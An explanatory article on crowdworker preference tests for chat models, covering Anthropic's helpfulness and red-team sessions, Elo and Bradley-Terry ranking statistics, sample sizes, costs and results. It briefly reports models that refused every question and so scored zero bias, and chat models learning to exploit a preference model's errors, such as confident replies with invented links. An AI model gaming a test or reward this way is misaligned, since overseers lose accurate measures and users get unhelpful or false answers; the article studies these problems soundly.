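# Crowdworker preference tests of AI helpfulness and harmlessness, and their limits

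## How a crowdworker preference test works

A crowdworker preference test compares AI language models by asking paid members of the public to choose between their replies. A developer recruits crowdworkers, people who do short jobs through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and each worker holds a typed conversation with two models at once. After every message, the worker sees two replies side by side and picks the more helpful reply in one version of the test or the more harmful reply in the other. The developer can rank its models using thousands of these choices. Researchers also call the procedure an A/B test or a pairwise comparison.

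These tests evaluate chat models, which developers make by adapting language models to conversation. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and without this adaptation it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. A chat model generates its words partly at random, so it can produce two quite different replies to the same message. Workers can therefore compare two replies from the same model or replies from different models.

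Workers' choices are also used to train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for how good a letter to a landlord is. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called the preference model or reward model, learns to predict which reply they would choose. The developer then trains the chat model to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. The preference model scores these replies because the chat model produces far more of them during training than anyone could pay raters to read.

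### One session

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its sessions. The worker opens a web page, reads brief instructions and types a message to the assistant. The message can be anything that works as text, such as a question, a document to edit or a plan to discuss. The page shows two replies, A and B, and the worker picks one using a row of buttons that also records how strong the preference is, with near-ties in the middle. The conversation continues from the chosen reply. The worker writes a follow-up and chooses between two new replies. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

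Those four comparisons are not independent, because each choice affects the rest of the conversation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the interface and suspected a subtle bias, in which weaker models may do worse early in a conversation and so limit where it can go later. They did not measure the effect.

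In tests that rank models, two different models each supply one reply at every turn. Askell and colleagues randomised which model appeared as A or B, in case workers favoured a position on the screen. They also slowed the text to the pace of the slowest model, because workers could otherwise have identified the models by their speed.

Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the data contain no ties. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one. Anthropic's instructions asked workers to use the middle buttons when two replies were equally good or equally bad, and especially when both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model a bad habit. Workers who clicked in the middle were in effect abstaining, so the data don't show how often workers could see little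 difference between two replies.

### Seeking help and provoking harm

Anthropic ran two tasks through nearly identical screens. In the first, the worker asks for help with something and picks the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the second, the worker red-teams the model, deliberately trying to get it to produce harmful output such as abusive language or help planning a bank robbery, and picks the more harmful reply. As a result, a help-seeking conversation tends to improve as it goes along, while a red-team conversation gets steadily worse. Bai and colleagues came to regret this difference when they trained models on both.

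*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the red-team sessions differed. Before starting, the worker wrote a short note on the planned attack. Anthropic asked workers to keep each conversation to one topic and about four turns, and to be creative rather than use obvious profanity. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid task. The software assigned a model at random, and workers did not know which one they had.

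Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for showing the attacker two replies per turn when the goal is to find a model's faults. The attacker gets twice as many chances to catch a bad reply, and each choice produces a labelled pair for training a preference model on what people find harmful.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They said their goal was to test training techniques, and they preferred not to prescribe values. They also hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Ganguli and colleagues also declined to define "harmful", because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

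For the help-seeking task, Anthropic guided workers' judgments by linking to a page of longer instructions with worked examples. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called a reply that names an exact fare terrible, because the assistant cannot know it, and called a reply that admits to having no live prices but offers a rough estimate good. Anthropic also told workers to check specific factual claims, to distrust any web link, and that lying is not helpful. The assistant was also supposed to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the definition of helpfulness included some harmlessness.

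In a message to its regular workers, Anthropic suggested that they treat confident factual errors as harmful and try nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Workers may therefore have chosen a reply as "more harmful" either because it helped with a crime, such as bank robbery, or because it confidently stated something false.

It is unclear how closely workers followed these instructions. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, despite the warning. They thought such links were among the easiest falsehoods to expose. A label in these data is best read as one person's judgment, under light guidance, of what seemed helpful and honest.

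### Who did the choosing

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform, describes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* how "requesters" posted small jobs and workers with the right approval took them. Anthropic admitted only workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification, given to people with a strong record. It had tried the general and international pools, and spot checks suggested much poorer work, though nobody studied the difference systematically. It also hired people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace where employers can pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk paid per task, which rewarded speed. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from Upwork and easier to get many conversations from Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of their data.

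Early in the project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic read only these workers' conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied they were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep. The select group grew to about 30 people, half of them from Upwork, who received the high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers daily over Slack. A larger, looser pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red teaming. In the red-team study, about 50 of the 324 participants also carried out about 80% of the attacks.

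When a developer reports what "crowdworkers prefer", the preferences may come from only a few dozen people. The 324 red-teamers were also not a cross-section of the country. Only 115 of them answered a demographic survey, but about two thirds of those had a college degree, twice the share in the US census.

Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers by how well they judged replies. It checked their judgment only in retrospect, on about 320 comparisons, and found poor agreement, with its own researchers and the crowdworkers making the same choice about 63% of the time. In data labelling, researchers usually label a small sample carefully, mix those items into every worker's queue, and drop workers who often get them wrong. Bai and colleagues explain that this method suited their set-up badly because each worker wrote a different conversation, which left no common set of items to check, and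 because the models the workers talked to changed frequently.

The researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who took on harder topics often had lower agreement with their reviewers, because choosing between two replies gets more difficult as a conversation gets more sophisticated. Filtering on agreement would have removed some of the best contributors. The researchers also tried using workers' skill at reviewing to predict their skill at writing conversations, but the results matched poorly with their own spot checks.

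Instead, the researchers relied on the conjecture that people who write well and draw the assistant into interesting discussions also judge its replies well. This is plausible and easy to apply, but it directly selects only for good conversation. The spot checks could not show whether the same people notice a wrong date or an invented statistic.

Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close Mechanical Turk, that workforce's main platform, on 30 September, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. Many AI developers had already left. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that they now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. Side-by-side comparison works the same way wherever the raters come from, but results from 2021 and 2022 reflect the preferences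 of a kind of rater that developers now use less.

### One interface, two products

Each choice in these sessions could be used to train a preference model, as an example of which reply a worker preferred. When the two replies came from different models, the choice could also be used to compare those models. A model's win rate against another is the share of their comparisons that it won. Researchers usually convert win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate competitive chess players.

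Bai and colleagues collected their training data in three rounds:

| Models in the conversation | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early chat model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several drafts (usually 16) as scored by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, with a new version roughly every week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

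In the last round, Anthropic often ran several versions of the model at once, so it could use the same conversations to collect new training data and to check whether the latest version was an improvement. It also added the comparisons made for ranking to the training set.

The workers who judged the finished models came largely from the same pool as those whose choices were used to train them. A high win rate is therefore good evidence that training moved the model towards what these workers like, but weaker evidence that other people would like it. Bai and colleagues note the same limit for their preference model, whose scores can predict users' preferences only if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

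### From video clips to conversations

The method began with video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score. They showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed a better attempt at a task they had described in a sentence or two. Contractors could also call the clips equal or say they could not compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs that could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

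Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent about which of two clips is better than about how many points a clip deserves. To turn comparisons back into points they fitted a reward model. In its simplest form, if the model gives A the score r(A) and B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

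Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The preference models of the chat era use the same relation between scores and choices. To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, since people make mistakes at some steady rate even when one clip is plainly better.

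With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to the performance that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true score. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. They found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies never ended. Anthropic took the same approach five years later with its weekly updates.

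In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to open-ended chat, using one interface both to collect feedback and to compare models. They gathered about 6,000 model comparisons, in which workers chose the more helpful and honest reply, and noted that a very similar interface would work for red teaming. Bai and colleagues based the two separate tasks on this work.

The move from comparing video clips to comparing chat replies changed the rater's job more than it changed the interface. A contractor watching a robot had a one-line goal and could quickly see which clip came closer to it. A crowdworker in a chat has to invent the task, read two replies that may run to several paragraphs, decide what would count as help, and perhaps look something up.

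### Anthropic's own list of problems

Anthropic's post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) describes six kinds of evaluation the company had tried, in order of increasing difficulty, with crowdworker tests third. At the time, Anthropic relied "mainly (but not entirely)" on crowdworker tests for human evaluation, and it named two benefits. The tests resemble real use, since people hold a conversation with the model, and they let a developer rank models against one another.

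Conversations with a model resemble real use more closely than multiple-choice exams do, and they avoid some of the exams' formatting problems. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, Anthropic found that trivial changes of format, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy by about 5%. Conversations have no answer options to relabel. They are still only partly realistic, because crowdworkers ask for help as part of their job and are seldom affected by the answer.

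Anthropic also listed three limitations, the first of which covers two problems. One is that the tests take money and work. The developer has to pay platforms or contractors, build a custom interface, write careful instructions, store and analyse the results, and deal with the known ethical difficulties of employing crowdworkers. The other is that harmlessness tests risk exposing people to harmful output. Spending more does not reduce this risk, because a larger red-team sample means people have to read more of that output.

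The second limitation is that results can vary significantly with the rater. Anthropic noted that raters' creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws may affect their judgments. When it selected workers in 2022, it looked closely at creativity, judged by the variety of their conversations, but did not directly test their ability to spot flaws.

Finally, the two qualities being tested can conflict. A model that answers every request with an apology and a refusal avoids harm but is not helpful. Anthropic had the same problem in a test of social bias. Staff were pleased when some of its models earned a perfect score of zero bias, until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, which they were not. For preference tests, the company left open what the right balance is between helpfulness and harmlessness, what number would show that a model has enough of each,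 and which other values a test should cover.

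## From choices to a ranking, and what it costs

To turn workers' choices into a ranking, researchers give each AI model a single number for its strength, and use the gap between two numbers to predict how often one model will beat the other. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. On the Elo scale, it puts the probability that a worker prefers A's reply to B's at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)),

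where E_A and E_B are the two models' scores. Christiano and colleagues used the same relation for their video clips, in powers of e instead of powers of ten. Bai and colleagues convert between the two by counting one point of preference-model score as about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

A 57% win rate means odds of 57 to 43, or about 1.33. The base-10 logarithm of those odds is about 0.122, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of 49 points. A 52% win rate gives a gap of 14 points, and odds of ten to one give a gap of 400.

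With two models, the gap between their scores is the win rate expressed on a different scale. With more than two, the analyst finds the scores that make the full set of recorded choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Each model's predicted number of wins under these scores equals its actual number.

The fit can also rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, the gaps add up to 98 points and A should beat C about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists this ability among the advantages of Bradley-Terry scores for Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. Most recent statistical work on such rankings uses Chatbot Arena's votes, because they are public and there are millions of them, but the same arithmetic applies to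 the choices of paid crowdworkers.

Chess's Elo system instead updates both players' ratings after every game. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that this makes newer comparisons weigh more than older ones, so the ranking depends on the order of the comparisons. Favoring recent results makes sense for a chess player who improves, but not for a model that stays fixed. Chatbot Arena started with Elo's updates and later switched to Bradley-Terry. An AI model's "Elo score" is now often a Bradley-Terry score on Elo's scale.

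### How many comparisons a test needs

A developer who tests whether a new version of a model beats the old one will rarely measure a win rate of exactly 50%, even if the two are equally good. The win rate's standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is about 1/(2√n) for n comparisons, or 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons.

At the usual 5% significance level, a developer accepts a one-in-20 risk of announcing a difference between equal models, and so announces one only when the measured rate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true rate lay exactly there, the measured rate would fall short about half the time. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true rate has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, the requirement is

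n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ².

The reappearance of 1.96 is a coincidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with 90% power, which raises the constant to 2.63.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 57% | 49 | 400 | 540 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
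| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin between two versions quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which is better, so a developer pays for more comparisons as its successive versions become more alike. These are best-case figures, since they count only decisive comparisons and assume that each is independent of the rest.

Close contests are common enough to matter. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of them the win rate was within 10 points of even, and the typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power. Lee concludes that an inconclusive test often means too few judgments rather than equally good models, which follows from the formula. The sample is small and includes only pairs that attracted many votes, so the share of close contests in a developer's own tests could be quite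 different.

Lee advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons, estimating the margin, and using that to calculate the size of the full test. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies a full test of about 731 comparisons. But the standard error of a 50-comparison pilot is 7 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full test would need only about 66 comparisons, and at 50% no number would be enough. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large difference, but it can't distinguish a true win rate of 52% from one of 57%.

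### Repeated choices by the same workers

Comparisons by the same worker are not independent, because workers have tastes. Someone who likes long replies will keep choosing the wordier model, and the fiftieth such choice adds little to the first 49. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of comparisons per worker and r is the correlation between two choices by the same worker. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would carry the same information.

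If 20 workers each make 50 comparisons and r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 comparisons then provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that individual workers' win rates for model A vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the average were 50%, many workers would be around 40% or 60%. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and a developer would have to estimate the real correlation from its own workers' choices.

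Collecting more comparisons from the same people soon adds little. As the number of comparisons grows, the effective sample approaches the number of workers divided by r, which is 400 for 20 workers. A developer needs an effective sample of 400 to tell 57% from 50%, so 20 workers could get close to that but never reach it. Telling 52% from 50% would take at least 245 workers, however many comparisons each one made. This limit matters in practice because Anthropic drew most of its early data from a group of about 20 workers.

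The correction applies when a developer wants to generalise beyond the workers it hired, as most do. If it only wants to know what those 20 people prefer, it can count every comparison in full.

There is little evidence on the size of the problem. Lee checked for correlation among votes on the same prompt and found that it made almost no difference. But Chatbot Arena's users seldom repeat a prompt, so there was little such correlation to find, and the check does not cover repeated votes by one person. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Chatbot Arena data do not identify voters, and that one person may have voted many times.

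Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, could group votes by voter in an older release. This produced less uncertainty about the effect they were studying than grouping votes by model family. That is mildly reassuring about a public website, but offers little reassurance to a developer with 20 regular workers.

### Ties and undecided workers

Dropping the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, hides how often workers were undecided. Suppose 40% of workers' answers are undecided and A wins 60% of the rest. The reported win rate is 60%, but it would be wrong to say that workers prefer A 60% of the time. Out of every 100 comparisons, they clearly preferred A in only 36, preferred B in 24 and were undecided in 40.

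Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss. In the example, this lowers A's win rate to 56% and shrinks its lead from 70 Elo points to 42. Two developers who treat ties differently can therefore report different gaps from the same choices.

Other models give ties their own probability. In Davidson's version, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν, where d is the gap in strength and ν is the tendency to tie. In the example, d is about 0.41 and ν is about 1.36. Reporting both numbers shows how strongly the decided workers lean and how many could not decide. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares 30 configurations of such models, with and without ties, on Chatbot Arena votes.

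A 40% share of undecided answers is realistic. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of recent Chatbot Arena votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third picked no winner. Bakshi and colleagues found ties in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model. A developer comparing a new version with an old one should expect to discard a large share of the answers it pays for.

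### No level of "safe enough"

Only the gaps between scores have meaning, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged. Chatbot Arena fixes its scale by assigning one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114, but any other number would work. A model can rank first for harmlessness because its rivals are worse, and still explain how to rob a bank. Anthropic asked which number would show that a model is sufficiently harmless, but no score on this scale can show that.

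Scores from separate tests are hard to compare, even when the models are similar. Bai and colleagues tested a type of model that Askell and colleagues had tested the year before, and found smaller Elo gaps. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that the workers may also have changed, or may have come to expect more after getting used to better models.

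The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgment, that neither reply was good enough for that voter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies these votes for that reason, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excludes them. Anthropic's workers had no such button, so their mid-scale answers mixed pairs of bad replies with pairs of equally good ones. A developer that counted the bad pairs separately would learn, at no extra cost, how often both its models fail.

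### One strength per model

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. A may beat B on accuracy, B may beat C on brevity and C may beat A on tone.

Cycles can also appear when every worker is consistent. Suppose a third of workers rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of workers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair when the actual split is 67 to 33.

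This is an extreme case, and real votes seem to fit a ranking much better. In Bakshi and colleagues' analysis of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than models that do not. Cycles are therefore a real gap in the theory, but they probably cause little error in a leaderboard of this kind.

Averaging over different qualities matters more. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, used a language model to infer the likely reason for each of about 18,000 Chatbot Arena choices, then calculated Elo scores for each reason. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, where the older GPT-3.5 came first. Google's PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness. The inferred reasons are guesses, although human raters picked the same reason more than 70% of the time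 when asked to explain a choice. A developer who needs short answers could choose the wrong model by relying on the overall ranking.

Bakshi and colleagues found a different failure in the comparison developers make most often, which is between closely related models. Votes between these models are more lopsided than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B, for example, wins 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply 60.3%. This is probably because related models answer in similar ways, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, and one model is often clearly better on those.

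To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied each score gap by a factor that depended on how closely the models were related. The factor was 1 for unrelated models and 1.37 for versions of the same model, which turns a predicted 55% win rate into about 57%. A smaller set of newer votes gave 1.24 for versions. When the researchers kept all the ties, using Davidson's model, the original estimate fell from 1.37 to 1.21.

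This correction hardly changes the leaderboard's order, so the effect matters little for a public ranking. But it gives developers a good reason to compare a new version with the old one directly, rather than infer the result from how each did against other companies' models. Detecting a true 57% win rate takes only about half as many decisive comparisons as detecting a 55% one, though related models also produce more ties.

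### How stable the rankings are

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. They searched for the most influential votes, removed them and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

In the two removed votes, the second-placed model had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley-Terry fit, each vote affects a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, that difference is 0.05 for a win and 0.95 for a loss, so a loss has 19 times the effect. One odd judgment in favor of a weak opponent can therefore cancel many ordinary wins.

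Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to added and reversed votes. On a set of the same size, they needed to remove five votes or reverse three to change the top model. Altering votes at random barely changed the overall order. Making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average.

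These results are less alarming than they sound. Someone who can choose which two votes to delete can always swap two models that are almost level, and the random changes show that ordinary noise does not scramble the whole list. Still, first and second place may be a tie. Publishing a margin of error with each score helps, although Huang and colleagues found that even some rankings based on such margins lost their sole leader when they removed a few votes.

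The ranking from MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They attribute this to the experts and the questions, but MT-Bench also covers only six models. It averages over 200 votes per possible pair of models, while the Chatbot Arena set, with 64 models, averages fewer than 30. Having fewer models and more votes per pair could explain much of the difference.

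### A budget

The amount a developer pays raters for a test is roughly

comparisons × minutes per comparison × hourly pay / 60 × (1 + platform fee).

Vodrahalli and colleagues paid US raters on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, $12 an hour to judge the reasons behind Chatbot Arena choices. If workers in a preference test earned the same, each comparison took three minutes including the worker's typing, and the platform added a third to the pay, a comparison would cost 80 cents. The time and the fee are assumptions. At that rate, 400 comparisons would cost $320, and the 4,900 needed to distinguish 52% from 50% would cost about $3,900.

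That second figure is too low because it assumes that every answer is independent and picks a winner. If each worker makes five decisive comparisons and r is 0.05, the design effect of 1.2 raises the requirement to about 5,900 decisive comparisons. If more than a third of answers pick no winner, as on Chatbot Arena, workers must make about 9,200 comparisons in all, at a cost of $7,300. A harmlessness test of the same precision would roughly double the cost.

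The price per comparison varies widely with the assumptions. It is 20 cents if each comparison takes one minute and there is no fee. It is $3.33 if raters earn $30 an hour and take five minutes, with the same one-third fee. Slow models also add to the cost because workers have to wait for the text. Anthropic's workers reported that conversations took longer with the models that drafted several replies and showed the best one, and Anthropic raised their pay.

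Training data costs far more than a single test. At 80 cents each, the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' three rounds would cost about $130,000. This is an estimate based on the assumptions above, not a figure Anthropic reported.

Besides pay and fees, a preference test requires spending on the interface, instructions and data handling. Anthropic gives no prices for these, but it reports that a multiple-choice test of social bias took one of its best full-time engineers an uninterrupted week to set up and check. That test needed no raters or live conversations, so a chat interface for hundreds of crowdworkers is unlikely to take less time.

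For a single comparison between clearly different models, then, the engineering costs more than the workers. Workers account for a larger share of the cost when the models are close or when the developer repeats the test for every new version, because the developer can reuse the interface but has to pay for new comparisons each time. This helps explain why Anthropic describes the tests as "expensive and time-consuming". An AI company can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but collecting a large, well-spread sample for every weekly update requires ongoing work.

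### Where a developer can save

A developer with many models to rank can use fewer comparisons by choosing which pairs to compare. The information that one comparison gives about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one model has a 90% chance of winning, so the even contest is nearly three times as informative. Ten models form 45 pairs, and many of those would have a predictable winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues' method picks the pairs that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed fewer added comparisons to rate a chosen model precisely than the kind of adaptive sampling that Chatbot Arena uses.

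None of this helps a developer with just two models, since there is only one pair to compare. The developer could instead choose prompts adaptively, concentrating on the types where the models differ most. Lee shows mathematically that this cannot fix a weak test when the difference is spread thinly over all types of prompt, which appears to be the usual case in open-ended chat. Screening prompts first can help when a few types account for most of the difference, as when a new version improves only at coding.

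Lee also recommends a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts, arguing that MT-Bench produces larger margins than Chatbot Arena. Lee's figures do not clearly support this. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and MT-Bench also had the closest contests. Lee reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena, but almost no prompts were repeated, so that figure mixes real differences between prompts with chance variation in single votes. A fixed set may still be worthwhile because every worker judges the same material, but it gives up much of the realism that made live conversation attractive.

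A developer can also use each comparison twice, as Anthropic did when it added its ranking data to the training set, or give part of the work to AI judges, whose labels are much cheaper. But by this arithmetic, the largest saving comes from hiring more people and giving each of them fewer comparisons. For the same pay, 1,000 comparisons provide as much information as about 830 independent ones if 200 workers make five each, but only about 290 if 20 workers make 50 each. The developer then has to recruit, instruct and check ten times as many people, and Anthropic instead moved towards a small group it knew well.

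## What developers found with these tests

Anthropic used its early preference tests mainly to find out whether people talking to a chat model found it more helpful after RLHF. Bai and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The simplest had no RLHF. Anthropic trained it to answer as if it had just read sample conversations with an ideal assistant, which Anthropic had written. This technique is called context distillation. The second had gone through RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons. The third had also learned from comparisons between the replies of earlier RLHF models, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week. Workers clearly preferred the weekly-updated models, followed by the fixed-data models and then the model without RLHF.

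Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). RLHF improved workers' opinion of a model far more than making it larger did. This finding was useful to developers in 2022 because larger models cost more to train and run.

When a preference model picked the best of several drafts, as in Anthropic's second round of data collection, workers preferred responses picked from more drafts, up to 64, the most Anthropic tried. Very roughly, the weekly-updated models did at least as well as the best of 64 drafts, though the two tests used different data and settings.

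### Newer data or more data

The weekly-updated models also had about 20% more training data than the fixed-data ones, and Anthropic had improved its training settings in the meantime. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two more models with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. They trained one only on comparisons between replies by the early chat model, and the other on an even mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three rounds of data collection. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

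This is good evidence that the extra data and better settings were not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because only a third of the mixture came from the weekly-updated models, and another third came from the early model with its best drafts selected. The experiment shows that comparisons between better replies are more useful, but it can't separate the effects of the weekly updates and the selected drafts.

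Bai and colleagues think the quality of their workforce probably also rose during the project, and they say this complicates judging the weekly updates. Later comparisons could have been more useful partly because better workers made them. Making the two data sets equal in size does not correct for this. To do so, the researchers would have needed to have the same workers judge old and new models during the same weeks. Bai and colleagues also mention a possible effect in the other direction, because Anthropic discouraged repetition and its most experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

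Weekly updating was one way Anthropic's work differed from similar projects. OpenAI had also used people's comparisons and reinforcement learning to train its InstructGPT models, and Google had used absolute ratings to train its LaMDA models. But according to Bai and colleagues, neither company sent successive versions back to the raters to collect better data.

As the models improved, workers' choices became harder to predict. The final preference model picked the same reply as the worker 74% of the time in the first round of data, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Some of that decline is expected, because two good replies tend to be closer in quality than two chosen at random.

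### Predicted and actual scores

Bai and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which predicts workers' choices, could replace a preference test of the weekly-updated models. Workers compared versions saved at different points in training, and the Elo scores calculated from their choices were much lower than those the preference model predicted.

Anthropic trained a preference model only on helpfulness data and tested it on comparisons left out of its training data. The model's probabilities were very accurate. If it gave one reply a 70% chance of being chosen, workers chose that reply about 70% of the time.

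Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. First, the two sets of scores came from different conversations. For its prediction, the preference model scored a single new reply at the end of a conversation whose earlier replies came from other models. In the workers' tests, the models being compared wrote every reply.

The second reason is that gaps between scores may not add up. Suppose the preference model scores A two points above B, and B two points above C. A two-point gap implies a win rate of 88%, and workers' choices might match that rate for both pairs. The four-point gap between A and C then implies that A should win 98% of the time, but the real rate could well be lower.

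Third, if the preference model overrates a certain kind of reply, the chat model will learn to produce more of it during training.

To separate these causes, the researchers calculated the scores in two more ways. They first applied the preference model to the conversations that workers had actually had, removing the difference in material. This closed a significant part of the gap. They then used the model only to pick a winner in each of those comparisons and recalculated the Elo scores from its picks. This made little difference, so the size of the margins the model predicted was not the main problem. Its picks still favored the later versions more than the workers' choices did.

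Anthropic also looked for the third cause without using workers. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained a chat model to score well on one preference model and checked its replies with the other. The two gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the preference model used in training gave clearly higher scores than the other. This check is cheap, but Bai and colleagues call it inconclusive because both preference models could make the same mistakes. For example, if workers in both halves like confident replies with invented links, neither preference model will penalize them.

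Only new choices by people can reveal errors of that kind, and only if those people notice what the earlier workers missed. This gives a developer a strong reason to keep paying for preference tests after it has a good preference model, and a reason to recruit some raters from outside the group that supplied the training data.

### Models against hired writers

Bai and colleagues also compared their models with human writers. Anthropic hired the writers on Upwork, separately from its crowdworkers, based on their past work and reviews. It showed them some examples and asked them to write both sides of a fairly ideal conversation between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last reply and had two of their best models write one instead. Each model wrote 17 replies, and the researchers used the one that their preference model ranked in the middle, so that workers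 would see a typical reply.

Workers chose the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness over the writers about 57% of the time according to the paper's summary, or 56% according to its detailed account. They chose a second model, trained only for helpfulness, over the writers 51% of the time, which is best read as a tie.

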